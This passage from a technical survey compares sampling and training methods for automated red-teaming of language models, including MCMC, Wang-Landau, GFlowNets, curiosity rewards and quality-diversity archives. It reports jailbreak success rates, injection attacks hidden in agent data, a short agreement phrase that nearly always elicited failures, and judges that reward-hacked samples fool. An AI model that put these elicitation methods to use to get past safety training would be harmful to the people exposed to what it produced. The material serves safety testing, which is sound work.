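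An attacker looks for the worst case. The likelihood of the reply still matters to them, because the model samples its reply at random and a reply of probability p takes about 1/p attempts to get. But the attacker chooses the prompt, so how natural it sounds, or how often ordinary users would send it, does little to predict whether they will use it.

The choice can matter greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's failure rate at 5 × 10^(−12) on one question and 0.0015 on its most harmful paraphrase. An attacker would need about 200 billion attempts with the original and about 670 with the paraphrase. A target for adversarial testing should therefore keep the model's probabilities over replies but drop or at least weaken the preference for likely prompts. This makes the search less realistic, since without that preference it may return strings of tokens that only a machine would write.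 Real attackers do use such strings, so this is not necessarily a fault in adversarial testing.

### Texts that fool the judge

A strong tilt favours whatever scores highest, including harmless texts that the judge overrates. Suppose a model nearly always refuses, and refusals score 0. Once in 10,000 replies it writes something harmful that scores 8, and once in 10 million it writes something harmless that the judge mistakenly scores 10.

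| β | Refusals | Genuine failures | Misjudged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 94.7% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |

The sampler works correctly in every row. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. In their theorem, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or reverses exactly once as the weight on an imperfect score grows. The theorem is too general as printed, because it allows any bounded measure of true quality. If some far rarer genuine failures scored 20 in the example, they would eventually dominate the samples, and the share of genuine failures would rise again. For tilted distributions, the result does hold if true quality has a single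 peak when plotted against the score. Their method for finding the threshold requires some texts with known true quality, so a red team would have to label samples by hand at several values of β.

How bad the problem gets depends on the judge's largest errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true value plus an independent error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, texts selected for ever higher scores end up no better on average than unselected ones. If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper limit, selection keeps raising true value. When the score s is heavy-tailed by their definition, the average of exp(βs) is infinite for every positive β, so a tilted distribution would not exist. Texts of limited length have finite scores, so the distribution does exist for them, but a few extreme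 texts could still dominate the target. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) gives the same warning about exponential weighting. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly seemed to have thin tails, which is mildly reassuring.

The simplest fix is to cap the score. If every score above 8 counts as 8, the misjudged texts in the example stay a thousand times rarer than the genuine failures, no matter how strong the tilt is. The cap has to apply to each text because limiting only the average score can leave true value close to where it started, as Kwa and colleagues show. However, a serious failure and a worse one get the same score if both are above the cap, and the cap doesn't correct errors below it.

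Likelihood offers some protection because it keeps the sampler among texts that the model might write. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023) describes an experiment without that constraint, in which inputs to an image classifier were sampled from all possible pixel images, with no preference for realistic ones. The researchers looked at hundreds of representative samples for which the classifier's output was in the desired range, and found none that a person could recognise.

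But likely texts can fool a judge too, such as the repetitive ones from TinyStories. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score can be badly wrong even for texts close to a model's ordinary outputs, for example if it rewards length without properly checking correctness.

The best evidence on judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers attacked four open models, and people then rated 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, the automatic judge Angell and colleagues also used, had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the truly harmful replies from the rest in a set with equal numbers of each. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one of these four gave the more harmful of two replies the higher score between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

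Because people rated only flagged replies, this is a much harder test than telling harmful replies from plain refusals. But a strongly tilted chain spends its time among exactly such replies. If scores there barely track harm, turning up β adds nothing except judge errors. (How many flagged replies were false alarms is unclear. The paper's counts give 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, while the percentages beside them are the other way round. It also reports that replies become scarcer as the harm rating rises, which favours the counts.)

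Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Collecting several flagged replies per request worked better. If a fifth of flagged replies are truly harmful, one flagged reply gives a 20% chance that the model has failed, and ten independent ones give an 89% chance that it has failed at least once. Ten samples from a chain stuck on one peak may well all repeat the same false alarm, so a sampler that moves between peaks would help here.

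### Peaks and failure types

A sampler can move easily between peaks and still be slow to find new types of failure. Suppose one type has 97 peaks, because the model can express it in many languages and formats, and three other types have one peak each. A sampler that chose uniformly at random among the 100 peaks on every draw would still need about 183 draws on average to see all four types. This sampler mixes perfectly, but it does only slightly better than the one that needed 217 draws.

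The tester has some control over the peaks, since they depend on the sampler's moves. If one move can translate or reformat a whole reply, versions of the same failure in different languages become neighbours and may merge into one peak. Such a move makes the proposal more complicated, and the acceptance rule requires the proposal's probability in both directions.

In the opposite case, where several failure types share one peak, the chain needs to explore that peak thoroughly. A chain that moved quickly between peaks would miss some of the types, which may be why partial rewrites beat fresh texts in the fuzzing experiment. In both cases, the tester has to sort the samples by failure type, because counting the peaks visited is a poor substitute.

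### Proof that a failure exists

One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, however the tester found it. Detailed balance only ensures that samples appear in the right long-run proportions, so a search meant to cover many different failures can drop it.

The search can climb uphill after a long jump, and it can keep retrying a near miss until it gets a harmful reply. In the earlier example, retrying was ten times as fast as direct sampling.

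The tester loses any direct estimate of how common the failures are. The search can also settle more easily on its best find, whereas a valid chain must eventually leave it, though that may take impractically long. It seems better to search first, by whatever method works, and then use importance sampling to estimate how common the failures found are. A tester who still wants to use a chain can change the target so that the chain moves on more readily.

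### Equal time for every bin

If the shares of the failure types were known, dividing the target by them would make all four types equally common, and 8.3 independent draws would be enough on average. Wang and Landau published a way to learn the shares during the run in 2001. Physicists use it to sample systems evenly across their energy levels, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to neural networks with binary weights. A version for failure types would go like this:

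1. Sort the possible texts into bins, and give each bin k a number g(k), starting at 1.
2. Propose a text y from the current text x. Accept it with the usual MH probability, but with π(y)/g(bin of y) in place of π(y), and π(x)/g(bin of x) in place of π(x).
3. Multiply g for the bin where the chain now is by a factor slightly above 1.
4. Once the chain has spent about equal time in every bin, move the factor closer to 1 and start counting again.

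Each visit to a bin makes the sampler less likely to return to it, so g ends up proportional to the bins' shares of the original target. In the four-type example, each text of the rarest type gets 180 times the boost of a text of the most common type. A tester can still recover the original proportions by weighting each sample by its bin's g.

The choice of bins matters a great deal. In the three-state chain, with peaks A and B on either side of a valley V, the final weights would have these effects:

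| Bins | Time spent in the valley | Average steps from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 |
| One for A and V, one for B | 2% | 100 |
| One each for A, V and B | 33% | 6 |
| One for A and B, one for V | 50% | 4 |

If the bins follow failure types and the valley falls into one of them, the sampler spends equal time on each type, but the valley is no easier to cross. Physicists and statisticians usually define bins by density, as in the last row. Binning by density raises the valley but doesn't even out the peaks. A red-teamer would want to divide the texts by both type and density (or score), and would then spend a good part of the budget on harmless texts between the peaks.

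With many bins, the walk among them becomes slow. In *Performance Limitations of Flat Histogram Methods and Optimality of Wang-Landau Sampling*, Dayal and Trebst tested samplers on grids of tiny magnets that each point up or down. When they gave a sampler the exact weights from the start, its running time grew with system size at the same rate as when Wang-Landau had to learn them, so learning the weights is not the main obstacle. For two such systems, *On properties of the Wang–Landau algorithm* (2018) cites crossing times that grow as the side of the grid to the power 4.7 and about 5.7. Doubling the side thus multiplies the time by roughly 27 or 52, compared with 16 for an unhindered random walk over the energy levels. *Overcoming the critical slowing down of flat-histogram Monte Carlo simulations* describes how a deliberately uneven histogram, rather than equal time in each bin, can avoid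 much of the slowdown.

Łatuszyński and colleagues report mixed results. In their two-peak test, a parallel version of Wang-Landau found only one of the peaks in eight or more dimensions. It set the range of its bins from a trial run of plain Metropolis, which was itself stuck. On a satellite image of ice floes with 1,600 black-or-white pixels, it worked well and covered a much wider range of densities than plain Metropolis, taking 6.5 minutes to Metropolis's 4. Text is discrete like the image, but each position has tens of thousands of possible values instead of two.

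Two further drawbacks seem more serious for red-teaming. The algorithm can balance only the bins that the chain reaches, so it never finds a failure type that the proposals don't produce. It also gives bins full of judge errors as much time as any other bin. If a clustering program sorts the flagged replies into four real failure types and 16 kinds of false alarm, the chain will spend 80% of its time on false alarms, even if they were rare under the original target.

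### Penalties for repeats

A more direct way to discourage repetition is to make the target depend on where the chain has been. Hu, Ma and Eun (2025), in *Beyond Self-Repellent Kernels*, do this for random walks on networks. If v(x) is the share of past steps spent at state x, the chain's next step uses the target

π(x) × [v(x)/π(x)]^(−α),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 5, the value they used in most of their experiments, a state that has had twice its due share of visits loses a factor of 32. Unknown constants cancel as usual.

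The chain still provably converges to π, and the asymptotic variance of any average falls by a factor of 2α + 1, which is 11 for α = 5. The underlying sampler can be almost anything, including delayed rejection or multiple-try Metropolis. The factor is the same for every sampler, so delayed rejection keeps whatever per-step advantage it has over plain MH.

For coverage, though, convergence to π is a drawback. The penalty applies only to states visited more often than their probability under π, so the four failure types end up with the same shares as before. Even a chain that matched those shares exactly would produce the rarest type only once in 200 steps.

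A red-teamer could make the penalty permanent by counting visits per failure type and leaving out the division by π. Hu and colleagues don't study this version, but its resting point is easy to work out. If a type has share w in the original target, its share v of visits settles where v is proportional to w × v^(−α), so v is proportional to w^(1/(1 + α)). With α = 5, the four shares become 39%, 26%, 19% and 16%, and seeing all four types from that distribution takes 9.7 independent draws on average instead of 217. (Trained attackers can get a comparable push from a diversity term in their reward.)

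Counting by type is also necessary in practice, because with 10^94 possible texts, a chain that is moving at all will almost never return to the same one. Hu and colleagues tested networks of about 4,000 and 11,000 nodes, where a chain revisits states often enough for the counts to be informative. They leave very large spaces to future work, although they found that storing counts for only 10% of the states still brought samples more than 10% closer to the target.

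Other methods avoid storing a count for each state. One keeps a buffer of past samples and pushes the chain away from them according to distance. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this method's memory and computation grow with the buffer, and that it reaches the right target only with an infinite buffer. With text embeddings, the added computation would probably matter little, because measuring 10,000 distances takes far less computation than generating one reply. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* replaces the buffer with a running average of the slope of the log density, which needs only fixed memory, but text has no such slope. A follow-up, *Geometry-Aware Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026), still describes combining repulsion, convergence to the right target and fixed memory as difficult.

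All these methods, including Wang-Landau while it is learning, lack the Markov property because the next step depends on the whole history, not just the current text. The standard convergence theorems therefore don't apply. Łatuszyński and colleagues list replacement theorems, each with its own conditions on the target and on how the sampler adapts. These conditions matter only to a tester who wants to report a failure rate. A common solution is to learn the weights in a first phase, discard the samples from that phase, then freeze the weights and run an ordinary chain. With delayed rejection, the weights must also stay fixed until both attempts are over, because the acceptance rule compares forward and reverse moves under the same target.

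## Methods built to find many kinds of failure

Researchers usually automate red-teaming without Markov chains, by training one language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another model misbehave. A trained attacker produces new prompts with little computation, but it tends to repeat a few that work. Researchers have built methods to prevent this, and a delayed-rejection sampler would have to beat them.

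### Why trained attackers collapse

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against GPT-2-xl, an early language model. They rewarded it for eliciting toxic text and for writing prompts that were far apart in embedding space. On average, 31% of the replies to its prompts were toxic, compared with less than 1% of the model's unprompted text. When they removed the diversity reward, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced a toxic reply.

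A collapsed attacker can also have a high success rate. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker for reward alone against Gemma-2b-it, and it ended up writing essentially a single prompt. That prompt worked 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it and 91% of the time on a Mistral model, but never on any of nine other models.

Collapse can also be gradual. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran the same training three times with a larger attacker, rewarding only success. After 24 updates, the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but the prompts that each attacker wrote for a given harmful request had kept only 61% to 63% of their original spread in embedding space. In two of the runs the spread increased at first, once to 1.66 times its starting value, so an early check would have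 found no problem. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI's GPT-Red also collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

The usual training objective helps explain this. It is the average reward minus λ times a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives its ideal solution as the tilted distribution with β = 1/λ, so in theory reinforcement learning has the same target as an MCMC sampler. But ignoring most of that target lowers the objective very little. If an attacker perfectly reproduces a part that holds a share S of the probability and never writes anything else, the objective falls by only λ log(1/S). For example, if ten kinds of prompt split the probability equally and the attacker uses only one, the objective falls by 0.023 when λ = 0.01, the same as if the attacker's success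 rate had dropped by 2.3 percentage points. Noise in training can easily hide a difference that small.

### How to tell whether attacks are diverse

The most common measure of diversity is the average distance between prompt embeddings. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure on sets of known attack prompts. Sets that used one template for many harmful topics scored between 0.21 and 0.27, while sets that used many templates for a single topic scored between 0.26 and 0.50. The measure therefore mostly rated the single-topic sets as more diverse, which is the wrong order if the goal is to find many types of failure.

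Ding and colleagues prefer embeddings from a safety classifier, which has learned to tell harmful topics apart. With Llama Guard, sets covering many topics scored at least twice as high as sets covering one. But the two kinds of set scored about the same with DuoGuard, another safety classifier, so how well this measure works depends on the classifier.

Some papers measure only the variety of wording. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, report that 95% of the two-word sequences in their method's prompts were distinct, compared with 65% for the best competing method. This large gain doesn't show whether the prompts cover more kinds of failure.

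A more direct approach is to sort the findings into categories. Yun and colleagues use the categories of Llama Guard and calculate how often two randomly chosen prompts fall into different ones. This is the Gini–Simpson index. He and colleagues also use it in *ASPIRE* and note that it is relatively insensitive to rare categories. For example, a set with four failure types in shares of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005 scores only 0.18, while a set with two equally common types scores 0.5. Counting the categories avoids this problem, but the count grows with the number of samples. Both measures also miss failures that nobody has thought of, because no list of categories includes them.

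A cross-attack test compares methods without requiring a definition of diversity. The tester trains the target model to refuse the prompts that one method found, then attacks it with another method's prompts. If the second set still works, the first method must have missed something. This is close to how developers use red-teaming, and an attacker's success rate is a poor predictor of the test's result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers trained to hide malicious instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. One succeeded in 69% of training attempts and the other in 33%. The strongest of three unseen attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on the more successful attacker's output, compared with 27.5% for the other agent.

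They attribute this partly to repetition. Existing methods reward varied wording, so an attacker can earn the reward by rephrasing a single strategy. *PIPETTE* instead breaks attacks down into recurring components and rewards successful attacks that known components can't explain.

Cross-attacks can mislead too. An attacker that uses only one trick will score close to 100% if the other method missed that trick. The single prompt that worked on both Gemma and Mistral shows that attacks can carry over between models without any variety. A hardened model may also block attacks by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, which makes the prompts used to train it look more comprehensive than they are.

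### GFlowNets, a trained counterpart of MCMC

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues applied them to red-teaming in 2024. Their reward R(x) is the product of toxicity and naturalness that an MCMC sampler could use as its target density. For each prompt x in training, they minimise

[log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²,

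where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all prompts. If this error is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the distribution that a Markov chain with the same target would reach in the long run. The trained attacker can then draw independent prompts without waiting for a chain to mix. However, it has no acceptance step to correct whatever errors remain after training.

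This objective penalizes collapse much more severely than ordinary reinforcement learning. If the attacker writes some group of prompts a million times too rarely, each prompt in the group has an error of about (log 10⁶)², or 191. But the error affects training only when one of those prompts comes up, and this attacker would almost never write one. Lee and colleagues vary the sampling temperature and reuse earlier prompts from a buffer, which helps the attacker remember what it has found more than it helps the attacker find anything new. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and points out that the method relied on 3,003 toxic prompts that people had already collected. A Markov chain has the same difficulty finding new groups of prompts.

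The GFlowNet alone did poorly against models with safety training, and only 12% of its prompts worked on Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues added a second stage that started again from the original attacker and trained it on every first-stage prompt that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness. This raised the success rate to 85%, and between 23% and 77% of the prompts also worked on each of ten other models. Sampling in proportion to reward is what makes the method a counterpart of MCMC, but the final attacker no longer does this because the second stage weights its training prompts equally.

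The evidence that the prompts were varied was mainly the distance between their embeddings, though a model hardened with them also resisted other trained attackers best. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on newer small models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. The two stages raised the success rate from 8% to 79%, but the average similarity between prompts fell only from 0.62 to 0.54, and the researchers list variety as the main thing to improve.

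### Retraining the model under attack

Active Attacks changes the target model as the search goes on. Yun and colleagues:

1. train a GFlowNet attacker and collect its successful prompts;
2. train the target model to refuse those prompts;
3. reset the attacker to its original state and empty its buffer;
4. repeat this for about five rounds, then train a final attacker on the prompts from all of them.

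Once the model refuses the easy attacks, they stop earning a reward, and the new attacker has to find different ones. This resembles Wang-Landau sampling, but without the need to define bins in advance. Paraphrases of a known attack should also stop earning a reward, to the extent that the refusal training generalises to them, without anyone labelling them as the same failure.

In the cross-attack test, 31% of the prompts from Active Attacks worked on a model hardened against the plain GFlowNet, while only 0.07% of the plain GFlowNet's prompts worked on a model hardened against Active Attacks. The paper highlights the ratio of these numbers, over 400, but it is not very meaningful because the denominator is so small. Both methods made the same number of reward queries, and the extra refusal training added only 6% to the running time.

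Yun and colleagues also hardened four models with each method's prompts, then attacked them with prompts from all the methods. On average, the models blocked 99.7% of attacks after hardening with Active Attacks, 91.0% with the plain GFlowNet and 82.9% with an attacker rewarded for novelty. The prompts from Active Attacks also covered more varied harm categories, while the plain GFlowNet's examples were mostly different ways of asking how to find somebody's home address.

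These results are more direct evidence of coverage than embedding distances are, but some of the gain may come from excessive refusal. The hardened model did about as well as before on six standard benchmarks, none of which tests whether it refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is a plain moral question about prejudice, which a model ought to be able to answer. Prompts from later rounds worked on an altered version of the model, so a tester has to rerun them on the original before reporting them as faults in it.

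Retraining the target may not be enough to keep the prompts varied without also resetting the attacker. Tava also retrained the target after every round but kept the same attacker, and that attacker's prompts still became less varied. The two results are compatible because Tava measured the variety of the current attacker's prompts, while Active Attacks pools the prompts of several attackers, each of which may produce a fairly narrow range.

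### Removing the normalising constant

The learned estimate of Z is a weak point of GFlowNet training. Early in training it can be far off, which makes the error signal misleading. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove it by comparing two prompts, x and y, at a time:

[log(p(x)/p(y)) − log(R(x)/R(y))]².

The unknown constant cancels, as it does in the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. If this error is zero for every pair, the attacker again samples exactly in proportion to reward. In practice, training leaves out pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because random variation in the target model's replies could cause the difference.

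The theorem behind this requires the attacker to give every prompt a nonzero probability, but that probability can be too small to be of much use. Suppose two groups of prompts should each get half the probability, and the attacker generates the second only once in a million prompts. The average error over pairs of its own prompts is then about 0.0004, which would give training almost no signal that half the target is missing. Kwon and colleagues also use a buffer of high-reward prompts, which again helps only after the search has found some.

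The method was tested against a small Qwen model with 1,024 prompts per attacker. Unique attacks were counted by grouping the successful prompts by embedding similarity.

| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a curiosity reward | 37% | 4 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
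| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Three attackers with almost the same success rate differ by a factor of more than 40 in the number of unique attacks they found. The comparison with Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that its developers trained on other models, is less clear. Its 7.4% success rate means about 75 successful prompts, practically all of which counted as unique. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes, or roughly seven per group. With more prompts, Jailbreak-R1 might well have found more unique attacks than Stable-GFlowNet.

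The count also depends on embedding distance, so it may not match the number of failure types. Cross-attacks offer some independent support for Stable-GFlowNet's lead. Its prompts succeeded 23% of the time against a model hardened with the plain GFlowNet's prompts, and still formed 43 groups. The plain GFlowNet's prompts succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a model hardened with Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. However, the lead was often small on models that the attackers had not trained against. On Gemma 3, for example, Stable-GFlowNet found 35 unique attacks and Rainbow Teaming found 31.

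The most informative experiment changed the reward and the training objective separately. It counted unique attacks under four versions of the reward.

| Reward | Plain GFlowNet objective | Pairwise objective |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity × probability under a reference model | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity, with a minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity, with a minimum for its least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

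When the reward was toxicity alone, both attackers drifted into gibberish that the classifier scored as mildly toxic. Multiplying toxicity by the prompt's probability under the reference model prevented this but favoured the most ordinary prompts. Replacing that probability with a cutoff, which treats all sufficiently fluent prompts alike, increased the plain GFlowNet's count almost fivefold. Changing the training objective while keeping the original reward increased it by less than 50%. Improving the reward therefore helped much more than improving how the attacker sampled from it. Delayed rejection also changes only the sampling, so it could easily help much less than a better reward would.

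Kwon and colleagues did not test Active Attacks, so it is unclear which method covers more kinds of failure. The two methods could probably be combined, since one changes the objective and the other changes the model under attack. Neither paper's main comparison includes an MCMC sampler.

### Many replies to one prompt

The closest simple rival to a Markov chain over replies needs no trained attacker at all. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* keeps the prompt fixed and looks for unusual replies with a method called Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS). To produce 64 replies of 512 tokens, it:

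1. generates 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each;
2. keeps 256 that are fluent and far apart in embedding space, and extends each by 64 tokens;
3. keeps 64 of these by the same rule and completes them.

Most openings are refusals, and refusals resemble each other, so selecting for distance discards many of them and keeps the exceptions. Because the search uses no judge, it can keep harmful replies that a judge would overlook, though the experiments still need one to score the final results.

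Averaged over four models and four sets of harmful requests, PDPS found at least one harmful reply to 96% of the requests. Generating all 1,024 replies in full did equally well but used about five times as many tokens. Drawing 64 ordinary replies found a failure for 70% of the requests. This last comparison favors PDPS because its short openings also take computation, and the same number of tokens would produce about 208 ordinary replies. But if a person has to read every reply, comparing equal numbers of finished replies is reasonable.

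The evidence that PDPS finds more varied failures comes from nine measures of wording and embedding distance. On Qwen2.5-7B, its harmful replies scored as more diverse than ordinary samples on all nine. PDPS selects for embedding distance, so a high score on that measure is not surprising, and none of the nine measures the number of failure types.

A hardening test provides better evidence. Before training, 64 ordinary replies per request exposed a failure for 75% of requests. Training on harmful replies from ordinary sampling lowered this to 36%, and training on those from PDPS lowered it to 24%. The added variety evidently helped training, whether or not a person would call it new types of failure.

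PDPS can't select an opening that never appears among the first 1,024. On the larger model Qwen3-32B, it found failures for only 43% of one set of requests, and even 1,024 full replies reached only 56%. Adding a short phrase of agreement to the end of each prompt raised the rate to 100% for PDPS, and from 15% to 99% for ordinary sampling with 64 replies. With this phrase added, the choice of sampler made little difference.

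This is a hard baseline for delayed rejection to beat, because a chain that proposes completely new replies is no faster than direct sampling. PDPS needs the model's internal activations to measure distance, although the paper suggests that an outside tester could use another model's embeddings instead.

### Curiosity rewards and archives

Curiosity methods reward the attacker for prompts that differ from those it has already written. The reward usually depends on a prompt's average similarity to the whole history, and Zhao and colleagues show why this average responds too slowly to repetition. With 10,000 prompts in the history, one more changes the average by about a ten-thousandth, so an attacker that has found one unusual prompt can repeat it many times before the reward drops noticeably. Their method, DiveR-CT, compares each new prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history,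 so a repeat immediately loses most of its novelty reward. It also stops rewarding additional harm above a threshold, so the attacker can look for variety among prompts that are harmful enough.

Results with diversity rewards have been uneven. Lee and colleagues tested an attacker rewarded for novelty, and it found no successful prompts against Gemma-2b-it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that in one run, a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but with some other settings the term made training collapse. These rewards mostly measure embedding distance or wording, so even a successful run may not improve coverage.

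Quality-diversity archives are designed more explicitly for coverage. In the best-known version, MAP-Elites, the designer defines a grid of categories, and each cell holds the best attack of its kind found so far. The program picks a stored attack, alters it, and keeps the result if its cell is empty or holds a weaker attack. Rainbow Teaming does this for language models with a grid of risk categories and attack styles. The grid stops one very successful attack from crowding out other kinds. *EvoFlint* (2026), which warns that selecting on success alone yields "fifty variants of the same trick", builds an archive of attacks that span several conversation turns.

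An archive resembles Wang-Landau sampling with bins for failure types, but it can keep a rare failure that has been found only once. The number of filled cells directly measures coverage if the judge is right and the cells correspond to failure types.

That count applies only to the grid. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses an archive to find flaws in models that grade reasoning, points out that its five-by-five grid does not cover the space of possible texts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by text similarity instead of using a grid, so its groups depend on wording again. In Kwon and colleagues' cross-attacks, Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still succeeded 83% of the time against a model hardened with Rainbow Teaming's prompts, which suggests how much a fixed grid can leave out.
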